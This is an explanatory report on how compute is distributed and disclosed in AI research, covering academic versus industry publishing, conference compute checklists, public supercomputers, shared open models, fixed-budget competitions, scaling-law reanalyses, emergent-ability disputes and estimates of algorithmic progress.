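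Industry produced 17 of the 100 most-cited AI publications from 2021 but only six of the top 100 from 2024. One possible reason is that companies now publish less about their best work. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts or training data sizes of several of their most compute-intensive models. If companies are publishing less about their best work, publication records increasingly omit the research that uses the most compute, and academia's large share of papers partly reflects company secrecy. The 2024 ranking may also change as citations accumulate.

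### A natural experiment from 2012

The decline in academia's share of large models does not show which universities lost ground, or why. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) tried to isolate the cause. In 2012, a neural network trained on GPUs won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a margin that surprised researchers. GPUs then quickly became standard in AI research but mattered much less in other areas of computer science.

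Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019, ten of which were about AI. They used the other 47 conferences to estimate how many papers each group of institutions would have published at the AI conferences without the 2012 breakthrough, then compared the estimates with the actual numbers. The table shows the difference in papers per conference per year. In the first column of numbers, every group with an author on a paper gets full credit. In the second, the authors and their institutions share the credit.

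| Institutions | Full credit | Shared credit |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies in the Fortune Global 500 | +44 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | +18 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | −7 |

Much of the gain came from partnerships between companies and universities. Their joint papers rose by 41 per conference per year, compared with about 8 for papers written by companies alone. Most of the joint papers were with top-50 universities, and less prestigious universities had little chance of using a company's hardware this way.

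The method passed two checks. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect at software engineering conferences, where GPUs should not have mattered, and none when they pretended that the breakthrough had come in 2009. The sizes of the effects are less certain. With a different university ranking, the gain for the top 50 fell from 40 papers to 19, and the loss for universities ranked 301–500 was no longer distinguishable from zero.

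The bigger difficulty is that the 2012 contest, besides changing the demand for GPUs, made large private data sets more valuable and started a competition for people who understood neural networks. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom companies hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Their comparison therefore measures the effect of deep learning's rise as a whole. To isolate the effect of compute, they rely on an analysis of the papers' wording, which found that large technology companies published more on deep learning than universities did. A shortage of experts at universities would explain that result as well as a shortage of compute would.

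### Research on models that others trained

Academics have kept publishing partly by working on models that companies release. After Google released BERT in 2018, researchers could study it without paying to pretrain it. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the number of NeurIPS conference papers on BERT or its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65.

The same pattern appears in Hao and colleagues' data. About 49% of the foundation-model papers were mainly about inference and 36% about post-training. Only 13% were about pretraining, and these reported significantly more GPUs than the others. Inference papers grew fastest between 2022 and 2024. These shares include papers from companies, so they don't show that academics in particular have moved away from pretraining.

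Besiroglu and colleagues examined about 1.2 million papers on 25 topics to see whether academics were retreating from compute-intensive research. When compute-related words became 10% more common in a topic's abstracts, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.73%. The word list is loose, including "size", "million" and "days" as well as "GPU", but the researchers report that other reasonable lists produced broadly similar results.

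Academics may also have moved towards questions that companies care about. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, compared the content and citations of academic and industrial papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022. The two groups' papers grew more alike, particularly after major technical changes. At such times academia became less dominant as a source of knowledge, and citations between the two groups became more balanced. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, studied papers with published code and found that purely academic teams still worked quite differently from industrial ones. The shift towards industry's questions and practices came mainly from mixed academic-industrial teams, whose papers and code were also more successful.

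A lack of compute is only one explanation for these shifts. Besiroglu and colleagues also point to universities' shortage of specialised engineers and to academics' broader interests, since a small improvement to a well-studied method is worth more to a company than to a scientist. Capable free models also gave researchers a great deal to study, and many would probably have chosen inference and analysis even with unlimited GPUs.

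Research on finished models is also valuable. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested released models, which takes far less compute than training them, and cast doubt on many claimed gains in reasoning. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that universities should specialise in such evaluation instead of competing with companies.

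The hardest effect to measure is the research that nobody started. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use four GPUs, and the median paper in Hao and colleagues' data used four. This match doesn't show that four are enough, because researchers choose projects that fit their hardware. Someone who has four GPUs and a question that needs 64 will usually pick another question, and neither accepted nor rejected papers record that choice. A public computing programme could measure the effect if it awarded some of its machine time by lottery among qualified applicants and compared what the winners and losers went on to study.

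Answering some questions requires the original training materials as well as compute. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models and estimated that a purely academic team had about an 81% chance of releasing its code, compared with about 49% for a purely industrial team. Developers of leading models now release code far less often, and withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Without it, outsiders could not have repeated those runs exactly, even with enough GPUs.

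## What disclosure rules, public computers and shared models have changed

To narrow these gaps, conferences ask authors about their compute, governments pay for shared computers, some laboratories release entire training runs, and a few competitions limit what entrants may use. Completed forms and teams served are easy to count, but it is much harder to find out what would have happened without these measures.

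### What conferences ask

Hao and colleagues compared the rules of eight conferences. The table combines their comparison with the ACL family's checklist and the newer form from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference.

| Conference | Questions about compute |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Type of hardware, compute per run and in total, and whether the project used more than the paper reports |
| ICML | Type of hardware and amount of compute |
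| ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and EACL | Number of parameters, total computing budget and hardware |
| CVPR | Hardware (required), compute costs and efficiency (optional) |
| ICLR and COLM | None required, but authors may add a reproducibility statement |

The NeurIPS question about unreported work is the most useful for estimating how much compute a result took, since it covers preliminary and failed experiments. The ACL checklist also includes a question on whether a score comes from a single run or an average, which helps readers judge how far to trust it.

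The NeurIPS, ICML and ACL questions do not cover energy use or carbon emissions. NeurIPS (2026) tells researchers in its code of ethics to consider whether their work will produce substantial amounts of greenhouse gases, but does not ask for a figure.

In 2026, CVPR began requiring a separate compute form with every submission. The required part covers hardware and takes about five minutes, and the part on compute costs is optional. Teams report on a paper's primary experiments (CVPR, 2026), so they can complete the form without revealing the compute they used during development. NeurIPS introduced a similar, partly optional form the same year.

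Reviewers at both conferences make their decisions without this information. That gives authors less reason to understate their hardware, but it also means that nobody weighs the compute used for a result against its value, as Schwartz and colleagues wanted reviewers to in 2019. COLM instead reminds reviewers in its guidelines that most researchers lack large-scale compute, and asks them to take a chance on small experiments even though some of the findings will fail at larger scale.

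### Whether authors report more

Reporting of compute has increased at the conferences with the most detailed questions about it. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. The share naming a GPU model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the share also giving the number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%.

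The checklists probably contributed to this, but the evidence is indirect. Hao and colleagues found that conferences that enforce compute reporting tend to get more of it. But those conferences also differ in subject, and a field that trains more models has more hardware to report. Language research relied much more on GPUs in 2025 than in 2020, so reporting might have risen without any rule. A better test would follow one conference through a rule change and compare it with another whose rules stayed the same.

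Estimates of the reporting rate also depend on the papers sampled and the tool used to find the counts. Chen and colleagues found a GPU count together with a model in 38.5% of their papers, while Hao and colleagues found a count in 16.5% of foundation-model papers. Chen and colleagues tested their extraction method on 400 papers that people had annotated by hand, and it did well (an F1 score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect). The tool that Hao and colleagues used probably missed some counts, so some papers that seem to withhold this information may have reported it.

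Environmental reporting remains rare. McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026), in *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, used a language model to check all 5,285 main-track papers at NeurIPS 2025. About 40% reported computational cost in some form, and about 1% mentioned environmental impact. They chose the model by comparing eight on 200 papers, and the five strongest agreed on at least 90% of the answers. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with human readers, but the 1% figure would have to be very wrong for environmental reporting to be common.

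### What the disclosures have revealed

Hardware disclosures have let researchers study whether papers that use more compute are cited more. Chen and colleagues multiplied each paper's GPU count by the speed of its GPUs. Among papers from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth by this measure accounted for 84% to 90% of the total computing speed but only 27% to 32% of citations. After adjusting for year, conference and topic, they found that papers with ten times as much computing speed ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations on average. Adding speed to their statistical model explained less than half a percentage point more of the variation in citations. Their measure leaves out running time, so a paper that used four GPUs for a day counts the same as one that used them for a year.

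A compulsory form can also cover rejected papers, which publication records usually miss. CVPR received 16,092 submissions in 2026, and according to *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (2026), an attendee's blog post, acceptance correlated strongly with GPU count. The post suggests that teams with more GPUs can run more experiments and are more likely to find something that works. Running more experiments also makes a lucky result more likely. The post gives no figures, and teams with more GPUs may have other advantages, such as experienced engineers.

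None of this shows that disclosure reduces compute use. McGinness and colleagues expect it to, by analogy with people who eat better when they write down their meals. But as reporting spread, the speed of the median paper's hardware rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to four A100s, according to data from Chen and colleagues. Compute might have grown even faster without the checklists, but there is no comparison group to test this.

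### Inputs or a single number

Proposals for better reporting differ on what authors should publish. McGinness and colleagues want every paper to report the total mass of carbon dioxide emitted by its experiments. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* says a carbon figure is not enough, because outsiders often cannot reproduce it. It proposes a standard table with the training time, the number and type of chips, the server configuration, how busy the hardware was, and the data centre's type, efficiency and location. Training time and chip count are the inputs that matter most, but Epoch AI's database has both for only 15% of its 897 models.

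The inputs are more useful, since a reader can correct one wrong assumption without discarding the whole estimate. However, the proposed table covers only the final model's training, and for Olmo 3 that would leave out 82% of the GPU-hours. Adding the NeurIPS question about the whole project would fix this with little extra work for authors. *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open models, suggests asking for more disclosure from compute-intensive submissions than from small ones, so most of the paperwork would fall on the projects responsible for most of the emissions.

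McGinness and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing models, the "Smallest Model that Achieves the Job". A model counts as good enough if

A_best − A ≤ √(ΔA_best² + ΔA²)

Here A is the model's accuracy, ΔA is its uncertainty, and A_best is the accuracy of the most accurate candidate. The researcher picks the cheapest model that passes. If ΔA is the standard error, a cheaper model that is as good as its one competitor will fail about 16% of the time by chance. The rule also becomes more lenient as measurements get noisier, so a careless evaluation makes a small model easier to justify.

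Companies that publish no papers can ignore all these checklists, but since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required most developers of new general-purpose models to document the compute and energy used in training. They must give those documents to regulators on request but do not have to publish them.

### Public computers

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024, giving researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models. According to Allen and Taufer, it supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. An older programme, ACCESS, allocates time on national research computers and has served more than 2,000 institutions. It approves small requests quickly and sends large ones to competitive review.

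From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the top research category in the US, accounted for about 71% of the national computers' users and roughly three quarters of the computing time. These figures predate almost all of the NAIRR pilot. They also don't show that anyone else was turned away, since R1 universities employ many of the people who need a supercomputer. Comparing the success rates of similar applicants would be better evidence. R1 universities also differ widely in how much they spend on computing research. The median was $6.1 million at those in states that qualify for a federal programme to build research capacity, and $14.9 million at the others.

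The current award for ACCESS ends in 2027, and in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent NAIRR. The award is for setting up the centre, but at $2 per GPU-hour the same sum would pay for pretraining Olmo 3 32B about 17 times.

Europe's newest public supercomputers are large enough for such runs. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, and JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich, opened that September with about 24,000. The British government plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, and by October 2025 the EU had selected 19 "AI factories", centres that help companies and researchers use its supercomputers. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took 1.05 million GPU-hours. At the same speed per GPU, Isambard-AI could do it in eight days and JUPITER in two. Comparing two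 recipes with five seeds each would take ten runs and occupy all of Isambard-AI for 80 days.

Governments have already made allocations on this scale. The table compares the training compute of three models trained on public computers, estimated at six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Public computer | Parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (Olmo 3 32B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
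| BLOOM (2022) | Jean Zay, France | 176 billion | 366 billion | 0.4 |
| TildeOpen (2025) | LUMI, Finland | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 0.3 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Alps, Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 |

A Latvian company built TildeOpen after winning 2 million GPU-hours in an EU competition. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre developed Apertus, a fully open model whose pretraining took about six times as much compute as Olmo 3 32B's.

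An allocation that large could instead support many smaller projects. If the NAIRR pilot's 900 teams and educators equally shared the GPU-hours of one Olmo 3 32B pretraining run, each would get about 1,170. In the web-cleaning experiments of Yu and colleagues, that was enough to pretrain 45 models with 400 million parameters each. A small team could therefore compare two recipes with over 20 seeds each, but the better recipe at that size might not be better in larger models.

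Allen and Taufer count the people the programmes reached, but this does not show how much research the programmes added. Without them, some of the 900 would have used a university cluster or rented GPUs, and others would have dropped the project. Telling the two groups apart requires following up the applicants who were refused.

### One training run for many studies

A fully open model lets people study training without paying to train a model themselves. Researchers can use the checkpoints to find out when the model learned something, and the training data to check whether it was trained on a given sentence.

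Pythia is one of the most widely used sets of shared models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released it in 2023 in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The group trained each size on two versions of the same text collection and saved 154 checkpoints per model. Models trained on the same version received the text in the same order, so researchers can compare how different sizes respond to the same passage. Other groups have since used Pythia to study memorisation and to trace how individual features inside a network affect its answers.

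The training cost per study depends mostly on how many studies use the models. By the rule of six, pretraining Pythia's 16 models on about 300 billion tokens each took 8.9 × 10²² FLOP. On GPUs like Olmo 3's, at the same overall utilisation of 28%, that would take about 89,000 GPU-hours and cost about $180,000. More than a thousand papers have cited Pythia, though many only mention it. If 100 of them ran experiments on the models, the training cost comes to $1,800 per study, compared with $180,000 for a group that had to train the whole set itself. In the four metered projects, the total including development was 1.3 to 5.6 times the final runs alone. If the same was true of Pythia, development would raise the cost per study to between $2,300 and $10,000.

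Newer models have to be used in far more studies to reach the same cost per study. Training and development for Olmo 3 took 8.34 million GPU-hours, or $16.7 million at $2 an hour, so about 1,700 studies would have to use it to bring the cost down to $10,000 each. That calculation assigns the whole cost to research, although people also use Olmo 3 for practical tasks.

These figures overstate the saving if researchers would otherwise have chosen another free model. They probably would have in many cases, because most work on shared models doesn't need a fully open one. McGinness and colleagues found that 24% of NeurIPS 2025 papers used models they classed as open source. In Hao and colleagues' earlier sample, the most popular family was Llama, whose weights Meta released without the training data. Researchers studying how training works have far fewer alternatives.

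In 2025, Jacob Springer and colleagues used the checkpoints of OLMo-1B to study whether longer pretraining always helps. After the same fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Producing those checkpoints from scratch would have been far beyond most university budgets. The comparison depends on a single pretraining run, so the team added controlled experiments on smaller models.

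Everyone who uses a shared checkpoint also inherits the accidents of its training run. *PolyPythias* found that two of ten runs with 410 million parameters went wrong. If a laboratory had released only one of those two, every study of it would have described a failed run. A hundred papers on the same weights still cover only one random seed, and their agreement can make a quirk look like a general law. Marin 32B had a more visible problem. Its loss kept spiking during pretraining, and the developers changed the network's design partway through. They documented the change publicly, so users of the checkpoints can at least allow for it.

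Sharing can also increase total emissions even as it lowers the cost of each study, because people fine-tune a free model many times. *Position* calls for tracking the combined footprint of these derived models and for adding standard carbon and water fields to the websites that host them.

### Competitions with a fixed budget

In BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, or 10 million in a smaller category. The organisers then test the models on grammar and general language understanding. Entries based on a design called LTG-BERT won in the first year, and the organisers reported that these entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants independently tried giving their models easy text first and harder text later, as a child might get it, and mostly failed to improve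 the results. That negative finding is useful because so many teams tested the idea.

Limiting the text did not limit the compute, since entrants could train on the same words as often as they liked. After the 2024 competition, the organisers found a strong relationship between an entry's training compute and its score, so in 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes through the text.

BabyLM does not test whether the winning designs keep their lead with more data. Olmo 3 32B, for example, trained on tens of thousands of times as much text. The competition also deserves only part of the credit for LTG-BERT, because researchers in Oslo had published the design before the first results came out. BabyLM contributed by testing it against rivals on equal terms.

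In the nanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, entrants compete to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a set of web text as quickly as possible, using eight H100 GPUs. The starting recipe took 45 minutes, and by mid-2025 the record was under three minutes. Because results vary between runs, entrants have to submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target, a standard of evidence that few large-scale papers meet. A three-minute run costs about 80 cents at $2 per GPU-hour, so 20 runs cost about $16.

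At least one speedrun technique worked at much larger scale. Muon is an optimiser, the part of a training program that turns measured errors into changes to the weights. It balances the change to each weight matrix so that no single direction dominates, and it set a speedrun record in October 2024. In February 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half as much compute as the standard optimiser, AdamW, to reach the same loss. Moonshot first had to rescale Muon's updates and keep the weights from growing too large. It later used Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, which needed a further fix to keep the training stable.

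The size of the advantage is less certain. Later in 2025, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford compared Muon and similar optimisers with a carefully tuned AdamW. They trained models about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The speedrun showed that Muon was better for small models, but it could not show how much of the gain would remain in large ones. Muon also builds on an older method called Shampoo, so other researchers might have found it without the competition, though perhaps later.

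## What large training runs have taught

Researchers use speedruns and shared checkpoints to learn as much as they can from training runs that use little compute or are already finished. The best-known findings about language models came from work at a few companies that used far more compute. Not all of these findings required a large run, and outsiders have been able to check only some of them.

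### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

Before 2020, developers usually adapted a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that a large model could often do a new task given only examples in its prompt, the text it receives before answering, with no change to its weights. OpenAI trained eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. On a set of trivia questions, the largest model answered 64.3% correctly without examples and 71.2% with them. With sample sums in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition in the test right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got about half right.

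One run was enough to show that this kind of learning is possible. OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access to the model, so outsiders could test the model's behaviour but not study how training had produced it. In 2022, Meta trained OPT, a model of the same size, and got broadly similar results.

However, the ability did not need 175 billion parameters. In 2023, Touvron and colleagues at Meta reported that LLaMA-13B, trained on 1 trillion tokens, outperformed GPT-3 on most tests. By the rule of six, training it took 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of GPT-3's compute. A very large run revealed the effect in 2020, and better use of data then made it possible with much less compute.

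Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some of them in. Retraining would have cost too much, so they rescored the finished model using only the questions that did not overlap with its training data. On most tests, the score hardly changed.

### Chinchilla and the reanalysed plot

GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens of text per parameter. This was in line with a 2020 study in which Jared Kaplan and others, then at OpenAI, concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times as large on only about 1.9 times as much text.

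In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind used more than 400 training runs, on models from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to study how to divide compute between model size and training data. They concluded that the two should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind had used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and Gopher scored 60%.

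Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that, at the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, training by the newer rule reaches the same loss with 3.7 times less compute than training by the 2020 rule. This figure assumes that developers would otherwise have followed the 2020 rule exactly, and nobody knows how many did.

The lesson may not have needed large runs. According to research that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the 2020 study went wrong because its models were small, it left out the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into numbers, a big share of a small model), and it raised the learning rate to its peak over the same number of steps at every model size. In 2024, Porian and colleagues fixed problems like these and found almost exactly DeepMind's rule using models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. The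 70-billion-parameter run was still useful because it showed that the rule held well beyond the sizes used to find it.

DeepMind published neither the weights nor the measurements from the 400 runs, but it did publish a plot of them. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, read the positions and colours of about 240 points from the image file and refitted one of the paper's three analyses. That analysis used the formula

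L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss from having too small a model and the third is the loss from having too little data. If compute C is proportional to N × D, minimising the loss makes the best model size grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best amount of data as C^(α/(α+β)). They grow equally fast only when α and β are equal.

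DeepMind's values, about 0.34 and 0.28, did not fit the plotted points well. They implied that a model using Chinchilla's compute should be trained on around 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The refit gave 0.35 and 0.37, which implies that the best model for that compute has about 73 billion parameters and is trained on 18 tokens per parameter. This agrees with DeepMind's other two analyses and with the model it built.

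The published confidence intervals were also too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would require more than 600,000 runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so the published intervals were roughly 35 times narrower than the data could support. One of the Chinchilla researchers later confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early.

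Refitting the old measurements took almost no compute, but it was possible only because the original paper plotted every run. Refitting also cannot reveal a flaw in the runs themselves, such as a badly chosen learning rate.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

GPT-3's jump in arithmetic ability between 13 and 175 billion parameters looked impossible to predict from small experiments. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of similar cases and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. If many abilities appear this way, the only way to find out what a large model can do is to train one, which is a strong argument for paying for a large run.

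Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers often create the jump by how they score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all n tokens are right. Treating the tokens as independent, the score is

chance of a fully correct answer = pⁿ

If only fully correct answers count, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time scores 11% on ten-token answers. At 90% accuracy per token it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. Steady improvement on each token therefore looks like a sudden improvement in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jumps became smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests,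 appeared under one of two scoring rules.

This explains many of the 2022 graphs, but someone who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with only nine of its ten digits right. Partial credit makes the jump easier to predict, but the jump still matters to that user. Some jumps also appear under smoother scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models of several sizes stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, whichever kind of score the researchers used.

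A third explanation is chance variation between random seeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained small models with many seeds and found that, on some tasks, each run of a given size either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher with one run per size would see a jump between a run that happened to fail and a larger one that happened to succeed. Nearly all the evidence for emergence in the largest models comes from one run per size, so nobody knows how many of those jumps would occur at a different size, or disappear, with another seed.

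The dispute was still open in late 2026, and it had begun to matter in practice. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's pretraining losses and proposed that developers use pretraining loss to set shared limits on AI progress. One reason, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), is that a falling loss can be an early sign of abilities that no test has yet detected. Kaplan, now at Anthropic, replied with figures showing how much the loss can fail to capture. The capability score below is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

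| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, because o3 went through far more reinforcement learning. Loss is measured before that stage, so it doesn't reflect the resulting gains.

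The relation between loss and ability also seems to change over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The capability index did not speed up nearly as much, according to 机器之心. Pretraining loss still predicts well how strong a model is straight after pretraining, which is what Kaplan uses it for. Predicting a particular ability of the finished model is much harder, and developers often have to train the model to find out.

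### Algorithmic progress

Chinchilla is an example of algorithmic progress, which is any change in method or data that achieves the same performance with less compute. If such progress is fast, the performance of today's large training run will soon be achievable with much less compute, and the run's lasting value will be what people learned from it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate from 1,324 test scores of 179 models. They first placed all the models on one capability scale, even those that had never taken the same tests. They then assumed that

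capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, each trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Holding capability fixed, a year's progress therefore lowers the compute needed by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

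The central estimate is fragile. Each Llama generation had only four models, and the three generations gave yearly improvement factors of about 5, 4 and 20. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. The data also exclude failed models, because developers don't release them.

Ho and colleagues also had to assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for it by removing modern improvements from a small model one at a time. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the improvements overlapped, and together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the kind of network that most language researchers used before the Transformer. Including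 published estimates for methods they had not tested brought the total to 76.

They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. When they extended the curves to a typical 2023 budget, the advantage was 352-fold, and all the improvements combined gave a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule together accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

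The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiment had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is about a million times the compute at which the fitted curves begin. The researchers also found little earlier work on how to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Testing the figure directly would require training a huge LSTM that no one would want to use afterwards.

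If they are right, though, small experiments can miss the most valuable ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. The design might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. A university group testing it at the smaller size could easily mistake the gain for noise. Other methods help less as models grow. The optimiser Muon's advantage over AdamW, for example, shrank in larger models. Large runs therefore also expose ideas that don't help much at scale.

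Because some gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the same models have a constant twofold advantage and so show no yearly progress. Davidson thinks this distorts companies' own measurements very little, since they probably compare new methods with ones only a few months old, but asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

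The companies' recent disclosures are consistent with rapid algorithmic progress. Kaplan thinks better algorithms account for most of the growth in capability, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding that amount, 机器之心 reports. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate of progress from this because Anthropic has not published the compute used for each model. It also has not said which methods produced which gains, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

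Better algorithms are not a free alternative to compute, because researchers find them by running experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, doubling research compute with the same staff speeds up progress by 37%, and doubling both doubles the rate of progress. The exponents are assumptions, but the general point that research compute speeds up progress is consistent with the companies spending most of their money on research other than final runs. The developer has already spent elsewhere much of what it appears to save on the final run.

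### Models as scientific instruments

Besides teaching people about training itself, large training runs produce models that can help them discover things about the world, much as a telescope does. Three such discoveries from 2026 differ in how others can check them.

OpenAI used AI to prove that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists had relied on the theory for decades without a proof. The AI wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, but it cannot check whether the theorem is the one mathematicians wanted. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) describe how their committee of five checked this by comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and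 mathematics. OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relied on. On 25 November they released all their remaining material, including parts they had not yet assessed.

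Hurricane forecasts can be checked against what the storms actually do. Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared a Google DeepMind model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center up to early September. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30% five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well. Weather models of this kind don't need a giant training run. DeepMind's GraphCast, an influential weather model from 2023, had 37 million parameters and took about four weeks to train on 32 chips, or around 21,500 chip-hours. That is 2% of the chip-hours used to pretrain Olmo 3 32B, though the chips were different.

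In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests showed signs of binding for all five targets. UA.News reported that about 11% of the designs bound. Specialised biology models supplied some of the sequences and helped choose candidates, so the result doesn't show that a general model can replace them.

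All three count towards the value of training, and the main objection to single runs doesn't apply to them. A proof remains correct, and a protein still binds, even if a model trained with another seed would never have found them. Each discovery can be checked directly, so nobody has to repeat the training to trust it.

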